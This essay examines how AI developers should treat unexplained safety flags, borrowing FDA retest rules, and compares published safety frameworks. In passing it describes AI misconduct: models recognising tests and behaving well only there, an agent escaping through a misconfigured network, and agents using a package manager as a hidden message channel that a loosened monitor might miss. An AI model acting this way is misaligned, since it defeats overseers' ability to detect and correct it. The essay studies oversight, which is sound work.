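Drug manufacturers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a batch's test result falls outside the permitted limits, the batch may be bad, or the test may have gone wrong, for example because an analyst diluted a sample incorrectly. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993), the government accused a generic drug maker of serious manufacturing and testing failures, including in how it retested failed samples and released the batches. Regulators call retesting until a sample passes "testing into compliance".

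Judge Alfred Wolin did not fully accept either side's position. He rejected the view that one failed result always means a batch must be rejected, because laboratories make mistakes. But a company that blamed the laboratory had to investigate and find evidence of an error. It could retest, though not indefinitely. He indicated that passing three of four tests, or five of six, could not outweigh a failure, but passing seven of eight possibly could. He also wanted companies to finish their investigations within 30 business days.

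The FDA turned this into a procedure in its guidance *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production*, which it issued in 2006 and revised in 2022.

1. The analyst and a supervisor look for a laboratory error, ideally while the original test solutions still exist.
2. If they find none, the company extends the investigation to production and may retest the original sample, preferably with a different analyst.
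3. The company fixes the maximum number of retests in advance and does not adjust it in light of the results.
4. When the retests run out, the company evaluates the batch. If the results are still unsatisfactory, it rejects the batch or holds it for further investigation.

The company may set the failed result aside only if the investigators have identified a specific error, called an *assignable cause*. Otherwise, passing retests do not replace the failure, and the company has to consider all the results together.

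A company may still be able to release the batch. The FDA gives the example of a drug that should contain between 90% and 110% of the labelled dose. The first test gives 89.5%, and seven retests all give about 99%. Investigators find no laboratory error and nothing unusual in production, and the other tests on the batch agree with the retests. The company's quality unit might then conclude that the first result did not reflect the true quality of the batch, and release it. But the 89.5% stays in the record, where anyone who reviews later batches can see it. AI developers could do the same by counting an unexplained flag towards the total even when they decide it should not hold up a release.

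Wolin allowed 30 business days, while OpenAI's rule allows 30 minutes. The difference mostly reflects what happens during the investigation, rather than laxity on Wolin's part, because a batch can sit in a warehouse while the agent in OpenAI's rule is still running.

The seven retests should not transfer to AI so easily. In the FDA's example, they are evidence that the first result was a mistake because the analysts took each retest from the same well-mixed sample, so a true defect should have appeared in all of them. The FDA has treated tests for differences between individual tablets separately, since a good tablet does not show that a bad result for another tablet was a mistake. If one tablet in a hundred is bad, seven more tablets will all pass 93% of the time. Separate runs of a language model are more like separate tablets, because the same model can behave well in one run and badly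 in the next.

The procedure has not stopped manufacturers from testing into compliance either. FDA inspectors still cite them for dismissing failed results without an adequate investigation. Inspectors can identify these cases because manufacturers must keep the original result and record why they dismissed it. If an AI developer deleted cleared alerts, its own reviewers could not make the same check.

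### Why running the test again proves little

Teams that doubt a flag naturally rerun the test, and they are inclined to dismiss the flag if the behaviour doesn't recur. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000. A team that reruns the test 313 times, the number of prompts in StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of harmful requests, has a 73% chance (0.999³¹³) of missing the behaviour.

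| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance that 313 reruns all miss it | Reruns needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | practically zero | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 29,956 |

Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the team starts with two equally likely explanations, that the flag was a glitch that will never recur or that the model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs. After 313 clean reruns, the probability of misbehaviour falls only from 50% to 42%.

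Reruns still have some value. Kaur shows that a clean result on a benchmark of modest size is good evidence about common harms and can outweigh a single observed failure. This evidence weakens as the harm becomes rarer. After 520 clean prompts, a model that causes harm once in 1,000 prompts is hard to distinguish from one that does so half as often, because the likelihood ratio is 0.77.

A developer can use the original test to choose a sensible number of reruns. If the flag came up once in N runs, the behaviour may well occur about once in N. It takes roughly 3N reruns without a flag to make that rate implausible. Even those reruns would show only that the behaviour is rare, since the flagged run still happened. A behaviour that occurs once in 4,000 runs would occur about 25 times a day in a model that performs 100,000 such tasks daily.

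The calculation also assumes that reruns are independent, which is false if the model recognises them as tests and behaves well in all of them. Kaur points out that all the results then depend on a single strategy by the model, which limits how much evaluators can learn from any number of reruns. A rerun that differs from the original, for example because engineers have since patched the server, is even weaker evidence.

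It makes more sense to recreate the conditions in which the behaviour occurred. Engineers can restore the same version of the model with the same tools and context, and restart it many times from just before the flagged action. If a method brings out the behaviour in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one clean result cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. In Kaur's comparison, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean results from a fixed set of prompts that catches the behaviour once in 1,000 attempts.

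### What would clear a flag

If clean reruns are not enough to clear a flag, the rule must specify what evidence is. One reasonable standard is that engineers find a fault in the test and show that repairing it removes the flag under otherwise identical conditions, while the repaired test still catches known positives. Known positives are cases the team already knows to be dangerous, such as recordings of past incidents or models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave.

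The known positives matter because engineers can make almost any flag disappear by making the test less sensitive. Suppose a monitor raises an alert whenever an agent contacts the server that supplies software packages. Most of this traffic is harmless, so the engineers exempt it and the alerts stop. But according to Diario TI, OpenAI's agents used a package manager as an improvised message board in the Hugging Face incident. The exemption could have hidden that activity, and replaying the incident through the repaired monitor would reveal the mistake.

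The number of known positives limits what this check can establish. If the repaired test catches 20 out of 20, the team can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of similar cases. That result is little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of danger, but it does show that the repair hasn't disabled the test altogether.

An explanation must also account for the behavior that raised the flag. When an agent escapes through a badly configured network, the configuration explains how it got out but not why it tried. Engineers may be tempted to close the case once they correct the setting, but the flag is a false positive only if the agent was not doing what the alert suggested, for instance because it was instructed to use the network and never told to stay inside. A containment fault rarely explains a flag about a model's tendencies completely, although a grader fault often does.

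Once a team has confirmed a fault, it should check which other results the fault affected. The FDA expects a manufacturer to find out whether the cause of a failed result affected other batches. A developer would need to re-examine past clean results as well as past flags, since a grader that misclassifies some safe transcripts as dangerous may also misclassify some dangerous ones as safe.

### The case for putting the burden on developers

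In *Affirmative safety*, Akash Wasil and colleagues (2024) argued that companies building high-risk AI should have to show that their activities keep risks below acceptable levels, so that a regulator can act without first proving danger. The usual way to show this is with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. In *Safety Cases*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) grouped the arguments a developer might make into four kinds. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one. For models much more capable than people, the developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned credibility.

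A flag directly challenges such a case. If the argument rests on the model lacking a dangerous ability, and the model passes a test of that ability, the developer has to repair the argument or replace it, perhaps with one about controls. The structure of the argument therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, and nobody has to assign it separately for every flag.

The practical reasons for putting the burden on the developer are at least as strong as the principle. The developer has the model, the logs and the grader's code, so it can investigate in a day what an outsider might never establish. It also chose the test. If critics bore the burden, a developer could win by keeping poor records. Putting the burden on the developer gives it a reason to build tests whose flags are easy to check. Resolving doubts in the developer's favour also lets it take risks with other people's safety.

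Safety cases have failed elsewhere, though. In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet that left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and the Ministry of Defence accepted it. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years. On paper, those who wanted to fly had to show that the aircraft was safe, but open hazards didn't stop it from flying. Before the *Challenger* launch, by contrast, the engineers at Thiokol had noticed when the burden of proof shifted.

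### Objections, and some replies

Developers can object that they are being asked to prove a negative, and Kaur gives this objection some mathematical support. For any harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, seeing no harm in 100,000 independent trials cannot halve the odds that the model has that rate rather than half of it. Some of the dangers that worry people most might be rarer than that, and a developer that had to rule them out by testing could never release anything.

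The objection is much weaker against a burden to show that a flag is a false positive. "This grader misread a file name" is a positive claim that engineers can often prove. The difficulty returns when they search thoroughly and find no cause. The rule then needs a way to proceed without an explanation. Under the drug guidance, the quality unit can weigh the whole record and release the batch with the failure still on file. Where larger benchmarks cannot settle the matter, Kaur proposes to stop asking for them and rely on other evidence. A developer might show, for instance, that its controls would contain the behaviour even if the flag were correct.

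False alarms also cause expense and delay. OpenAI wrote that its stricter standards for research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra, it warned that safeguards might mistake customers' legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it, even for tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

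The number of needless pauses a strict default causes depends on the deadline. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer gets ten false top-priority alerts a week, and its teams can clear 70% of them within 30 minutes and 95% within four hours. A 30-minute deadline would then cause three needless pauses a week, and a four-hour deadline one every two weeks, but the longer deadline would also let a real breach continue for eight times as long. OpenAI has the data to make this calculation for its own system. CIOL notes, however, that it has not published how many false alerts led to interventions, so outsiders can't tell whether the 30-minute rule causes many needless pauses or almost none.

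Frequent needless pauses would also weaken the standard for clearing a flag. A team that has paused for nothing three times this week will accept the next innocent explanation too readily. I think this is a better reason to improve the monitors than to shift the burden of proof, since a permissive default would lead to equally careless clearances with less benefit.

Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle, in the strong form that forbids an activity until someone proves it safe, gives no guidance because every option carries risks, including the precaution. Strict drug approval protects patients from harmful drugs but also delays their access to good ones. A pause in AI development carries similar risks. It can delay defensive security tools, let a less careful company take the lead, or interrupt safety research. OpenAI's own restrictions held up so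 much work that the company had to choose what to move to secure environments first, and it chose safety and alignment research.

For catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate, Sunstein defended a narrower precautionary principle that gives special weight to the worst outcomes but still counts the downsides of avoiding them. Pausing one agent for a few hours easily passes that test, because the developer can save the agent's state and resume later, whereas nobody can undo a breach of another company's servers. Shelving a model for a year is much harder to justify on one unexplained flag. The strict burden therefore best suits minor, reversible actions, and keeping a more disruptive restriction in place should require more evidence.

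Provisional safeguards follow the same reasoning. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyber capability, and imposed stricter security controls while it continued to assess the model. It did not have to prove either danger or safety first. A provisional measure can become permanent because nobody finds a cause, or lapse because people stop paying attention to it. A fixed review date guards against both, provided that the safeguard stays in force if the review does not happen.

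It also matters who decides whether an explanation meets the standard. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee. The company therefore both bears the burden of proof and judges whether it has met it. Drug regulations go further by requiring each manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to reject a batch, although its members are still employees. An outside adjudicator would be more independent, but would struggle to answer a page and settle a dispute within 30 minutes. The developer's own teams can instead pause the activity under the default, and the outsider can decide when it may resume.

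Adjudicators have biases too. An adjudicator who is blamed for missing dangers but gets no credit for sensibly clearing a model will tend to keep models on hold. Critics have long said the same of drug reviewers. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help, as would later checking a sample of decisions against what investigators found.

Developers can also benefit from independent investigation. The credibility of a report that a fault caused a flag depends on who investigated it. If a developer relies on its own staff, who have a stake in the result, it will have trouble convincing others that a flag was a false positive, even when it was.

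## What developers' safety frameworks fix in advance

OpenAI's 30-minute rule assigns the burden of proof for a single alert, but OpenAI announced it in a blog post, not in its safety framework. A framework is the natural place for a rule about a series of flags. We can compare published frameworks against such a rule by asking whether the developer names the deciding tests, fixes a score or count, adds up repeated flags, assigns the burden of proof, and specifies an automatic consequence.

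None of the nine texts in the table contains a rule for accumulated flags, so the table covers only the other four questions.

| Developer and version | Deciding tests named? | Number fixed? | Burden of proof | Automatic consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | Yes, for autonomy | 50% success on autonomy tasks | Not assigned for disputed results | Stronger safeguards, or a pause until they are ready |
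| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | No | Only for the pace of AI progress | Anthropic must show that the model is far enough below a threshold | If it can't, it acts as though the model has crossed |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | No | Only for AI research | On developers, as a recommendation to the industry | Mostly Anthropic's own plans; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No | Only for AI self-improvement | OpenAI must show that safeguards suffice at High | Safeguards before release at High; a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |
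| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No | Alert thresholds, without published values | Google must make a safety case at a critical level | An assessment and a response plan |
| xAI, August 2025 | Yes, for some risks | Two maximum failure rates | On the model's developer, through the tests | Failing blocks deployment |
| Meta, February 2025 | No | No | Not assigned | No release at High; development stops at Critical |
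| Microsoft, February 2025 | No | No | Not assigned for disputed results | A deeper assessment after an early indicator; a pause if Microsoft cannot reduce the risk enough |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Only kinds of test | No | Not assigned for disputed results | No deployment above a threshold without safeguards |

Most developers commit to a consequence but don't specify which results will trigger it. Anthropic's policy has the longest public history, and over three years the company removed most of its original specific triggers.

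### Anthropic's 50% pass mark

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic (2023) placed its models of the time at ASL-2 and promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could protect them.

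A model could reach ASL-3 in two ways. The first was to substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic set no score for this and said experts still disagreed about how such misuse would happen. The second was to show early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50% aggregate success rate on tasks listed in an appendix. A model also qualified if it could meet either condition after further work that cost less than 1% as much as its training.

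This pass mark is the closest that any version of the policy came to a pre-committed rule. An aggregate score also solves part of the problem of repeated flags, because one decision covers many results and an innocent explanation for a single task changes the total only slightly. But the total covers one model at one time, so it doesn't include monitoring alerts or results from earlier versions.

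Even this mark leaves room for reinterpretation. Suppose a model succeeds at 11 of 20 tasks, or 55%. If reviewers discard three of those successes because the graders were faulty, its score becomes 8 of 17, or 47%, which is below the mark. Each exclusion may be justified, but a developer that fixes the score in advance also needs to fix the procedure for excluding tasks.

Anthropic also tried to get warnings early. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to leave a buffer, so that a model could grow sixfold in effective compute after a clean result without crossing the threshold. The company promised to define the ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model.

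### From a pass mark to an affirmative case

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these specified tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but the 50% mark no longer triggered those safeguards. Autonomy became a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it originally tested for did not warrant ASL-3 protection.

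Anthropic reasonably argued for the change on the grounds that a test written a year earlier may miss a new danger or flag models well short of the real threshold. The company also found it impractical to have the board approve each test beforehand because its best tests changed so often. Szollosi and colleagues raised much the same worry about preregistration, that people can commit themselves to an uninformative test.

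The new rule was stricter in one respect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the thresholds, it had to act as though the model had crossed them. A flag that nobody could explain therefore counted against the model, a default that suits a developer more worried about missing a danger than about a false alarm.

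The weakness was the phrase "sufficiently far". In the running example, one flag leaves a 92.5% probability that the model is harmless, and the policy did not specify whether that was enough. Anthropic bore the burden of proof, but it also chose the standard and judged whether it had met that standard. Outsiders could no longer compare a score with a number in the policy.

### Where Anthropic departed from its own text

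When Anthropic introduced the 2024 version, it published a review of how well it had followed the previous one. Its updated policy page (Anthropic, 2026) lists four departures.

| What happened | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline | Clarified the interval and extended it to six months |
| It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without amending the policy | Changed the text to remove an ambiguity about whether it had to |
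| Some evaluations lacked basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts | Began to track such gaps systematically |
| The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer | Acknowledged in the new policy that it could not estimate the buffer reliably |

Anthropic judged that all four departures had posed minimal risk. Few companies volunteer such a list, and a three-day delay matters little if it produces a better test, as Anthropic said this one had. The third departure seems to me the most serious for a rule about flags, because a test that doesn't draw out a model's full ability can give a clean result when it should have given a warning. Anthropic thought a substantial underestimate was unlikely.

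The replaced autonomy tasks illustrate the difficulty with naming tests. Anthropic had described the original tasks as placeholders and believed the new ones better measured whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It may well have been right, but the 50% mark was meaningful only for particular tasks, so changing the tasks also changed the trigger. A rule could allow such changes if the developer ran the old and new tests on the same model and published both results.

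Three of the four departures led Anthropic to revise the policy's text, not only its own practice. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track compliance better. It may be right about flexibility, because some of the original requirements were impractical. But a policy that becomes more flexible each time the company misses a requirement will eventually constrain the company very little.

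Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it dropped the promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance, because dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat levels, and agreed instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May, when it first activated ASL-3 protection, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the danger from biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal a model.

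### What version 3 fixes

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in version 3.0, released in February 2026, and revised it four times in the next five months. When newsletter writer Zinner linked to the policy on 12 November in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it was still version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

The central table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry recommendations put the burden of proof on developers. For example, a developer whose model could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons should make "a strong argument" that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, so the strictest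 burden of proof in the policy does not bind the company.

The policy does not name the evaluations that will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about them. Company experts write a *Risk Report* every three to six months, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway.

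That last argument reverses a principle of the 2023 version, in which Anthropic refused to measure its models' risk against other companies' language models because it feared a race to the bottom.

AI research is the one area where version 3.4 gives numbers. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI is plausibly responsible for much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so the factors multiply:

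if normal progress is a factor of 9 a year, double the pace is 9 × 9 = 81 a year

The pace must be twice what Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models.

These numbers still need a lot of interpretation. Anthropic rewrote the definition in April and again in July. The July revision excludes the case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, because overall progress might then be no faster than before. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

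Outside reviewers had the same difficulty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, almost exactly at the threshold, while most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed. In November, Anthropic said in a financial filing that it now considered the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models.

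Crossing this threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company's column promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment tests and published findings. Anthropic must obtain an independent review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model above the threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. It must also do so whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks, though it may then keep the review private. Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations:

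- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own protection is weaker than theirs.

In both situations, the trigger is evidence about other companies as well as about Anthropic's own model. Under the policy, Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, and it says it would strongly consider doing so, but a series of flags would not require it to.

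Risk Reports are the closest thing in version 3.4 to a review of the whole record. They cover all publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and must discuss the evidence and past decisions. A reader of successive reports might notice a pattern that no single investigation revealed, but the policy does not require the writers to count unresolved flags, or say how many would change the conclusion.

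In the August 2026 report, Anthropic does combine evidence when the evidence is reassuring. It concludes that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", based on four arguments that each support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining several moderate arguments is sensible if they can fail independently. A rule for flags would apply the same reasoning to warnings, and would also require checking in both cases whether a shared artefact explained the results. For instance, a model that recognised when it was being tested could weaken several of the reassuring arguments at once.

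### Anthropic's reasons

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with some successes. The company had built better classifiers for blocking dangerous requests because it needed to meet the ASL-3 standard, and other developers had adopted similar policies within months. Anthropic also gave three reasons why the old structure would not work at higher levels.

Anthropic found that test results were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. It called this the "zone of ambiguity". In February 2026 it had already written on its policy page that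 ruling out that a model had reached the AI research threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

Another reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act together, but governments had moved slowly, and unclear results made a weak case for joint action.

Finally, some safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security able to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promises by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was certain to comply, but thought this would defeat their purpose. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*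 reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

When nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer has more need to decide in advance what it will do while the question is open. The ambiguity is therefore a poor reason to give up fixed triggers. Anthropic's conduct supports this point. It says it applied the safeguards as a precaution in ambiguous cases, as the default in version 2 required. The ambiguity hindered its attempt to persuade outsiders more than its ability to act.

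The other two reasons concern the promised response rather than its trigger. They are reasons not to promise a long pause, or protection that no company can build, but they are weak reasons not to promise an independent investigation after a second unexplained flag. Anthropic could arrange that without other developers and at modest cost. Its policy could have kept fixed triggers for responses like this while making the most expensive responses depend on other developers.

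### The argument over hard commitments

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by two researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, was cautiously favourable. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow in practice. They valued the Risk Reports and the published safety goals, though both still rely largely on what the company says about itself. They worried most that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate replacements.

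Holden Karnofsky (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended Anthropic's rewrite of its scaling policy. He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

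In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalled that Anthropic employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment, unlike vaguer promises about not advancing AI capabilities, and had told him to hold the company to it. Another objection there was that Karnofsky had himself written a report advocating if-then commitments. A commitment that its maker can revise may still be valuable, since revisions are public and somewhat damaging to the maker's reputation. But it is less valuable if employees describe it as binding while the text allows revision.

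The dispute continued into the autumn. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, including that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered by listing sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying a model, filtering biology requests aggressively and supporting export controls. thezvi agreed that these were sacrifices, though he thought other considerations had forced several of them.

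Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue. It cannot replace a rule, because people outside the company learn of such decisions only afterwards and cannot predict the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that it could build AI safely. This promise has the form of an if-then commitment, but it does not state what result would show that the condition had been met. Amodei presents the company's latest measures as voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise over time.

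### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and defines two levels, High and Critical, for each. A model at the High level could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, while one at the Critical level could create new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

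In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High under OpenAI's framework if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, such as by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, and the framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

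These are strong consequences. The process for deciding whether a model has reached a level is looser.

1. OpenAI runs automated tests, each with an "indicator" threshold that it sets beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level.
2. If more evidence is needed, it conducts "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.
3. The Safety Advisory Group considers the evidence together and recommends what to do.
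4. OpenAI's leadership decides, but the board committee that oversees it can reverse the decision.

The indicator thresholds are pre-committed in a limited sense. The company fixes them before testing, but the framework does not list their values, and crossing one leads to further judgement rather than directly to a safeguard. The framework has no rule for a model that repeatedly crosses indicator thresholds and is cleared by a deep dive each time. The leadership can decide without the advisory group, so the group cannot block a release by withholding its opinion.

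The framework is more precise about self-improvement. A model can reach Critical by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic set its line at double the normal pace, and Google DeepMind also gives a doubling as an example. The three companies measure progress differently, but if AI tripled the pace of progress for long enough, it could cross the line at Anthropic and Google DeepMind and still fall short of OpenAI's Critical level. Such disagreements would not be visible if the companies used a phrase like "dramatic acceleration" instead of a number.

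OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework. The safety reviews described in its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, suggest that parts of the April 2025 process may be out of date. The post does not replace a revised framework, because it describes reviews without specifying which results must lead to which action.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to separating an early warning from a crossed threshold. Its *critical capability levels* are the levels at which a model, without further protection, could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets its alert thresholds below them.

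When a model passes an alert threshold, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires the company to assess how close the model is to the critical level, analyse the risk and prepare a response plan. It does not require a pause or specify which safeguards must follow. If the company concludes that the model has reached a critical level for misuse, it needs a safety case, and an internal governance body must find that case adequate before general release.

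The buffer between the two levels is sensible because it gives the company time to investigate an alert before a model reaches the critical level. But it also makes each alert easy to discount, since by design a model can pass an alert threshold and still be safe. If four successive models pass the same alert threshold and investigators judge each to be below the critical level, the framework calls for four assessments. It doesn't specify whether the fourth should build on the evidence from the first three, or whether the company should by then treat the critical level as reached. A simple addition would be a limit on how many times the company can clear models at the same alert threshold before an outside reviewer examines all the clearances together.

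The major developers have also become less precise about when they will test. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute doubled. Google DeepMind's first, in May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. Later versions of both frameworks do not set such intervals. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework sets how often the company will publish Risk Reports, but not how often it will run each test. Without knowing how many times a test will be run, outsiders cannot calculate how many false alarms to expect or judge whether three flags in a year is a lot. Frequent testing is still good, though, and Anthropic found that a rigid timetable can lead to rushed work.

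### Fixed numbers and defaults at other companies

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 contains the clearest numbers. It makes deployment depend on two rates. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about matters such as biological and chemical weapons, and must be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a public benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

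Anyone can understand these criteria, and an outsider with access to the model could check at least the second. They also show that a fixed number achieves little if it is the wrong one. A model that lied in 49% of cases on MASK would pass, and the limit on restricted queries tests how well the safeguards work rather than how dangerous the model would be without them.

A numerical limit also needs a limit on retests. Suppose a model must answer fewer than 5% of restricted queries to pass, but really answers 6%. It would still pass about 28% of the time on a random sample of 100 queries. If the developer could draw a new sample after each failure, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts would be about 80%. Drug regulators dealt with the temptation to keep retesting by making companies fix the maximum number of retests beforehand.

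Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 sets strong default actions but no scores. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios, Meta rates it High and does not release it. If the model would uniquely enable the scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta stops development. The decision depends almost entirely on how reviewers interpret words such as "significantly" and "uniquely", which leaves them as much freedom as the lack of a score would.

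Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, uses capability benchmarks as leading indicators and requires a deeper assessment when the results suggest that a model may have a dangerous ability. This automatic response is modest but useful, because the company doesn't have to agree about the danger before investigating further. Microsoft also says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. In a framework published the same month, Amazon promises not to deploy a model without appropriate safeguards if it exceeds a critical capability threshold. Amazon lists the kinds of tests it will use, including automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies, but does not specify what combination of results would count as exceeding the threshold.

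### How outside graders scored the frameworks

In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, published an assessment of twelve developers' safety frameworks. They based their 65 criteria on risk management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

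The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The most common gaps included a lack of quantitative limits on acceptable risk and of capability thresholds for pausing development. Both omissions make it harder to write a rule for repeated flags, because the number of flags that should trigger a pause depends on how much risk the developer will accept.

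The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, assesses companies more broadly. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, it collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, and asked a panel of independent experts to grade eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−.

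Both assessments find that even the leading companies fall well short, but their scores measure different things. SaferAI graded what companies had written, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework. The Institute's grades also reflect matters such as current harms and information sharing, so a C+ is little evidence of whether a company has set its triggers in advance. The Institute openly campaigns for stricter controls, which may influence its choice of indicators, although independent experts assign the grades.

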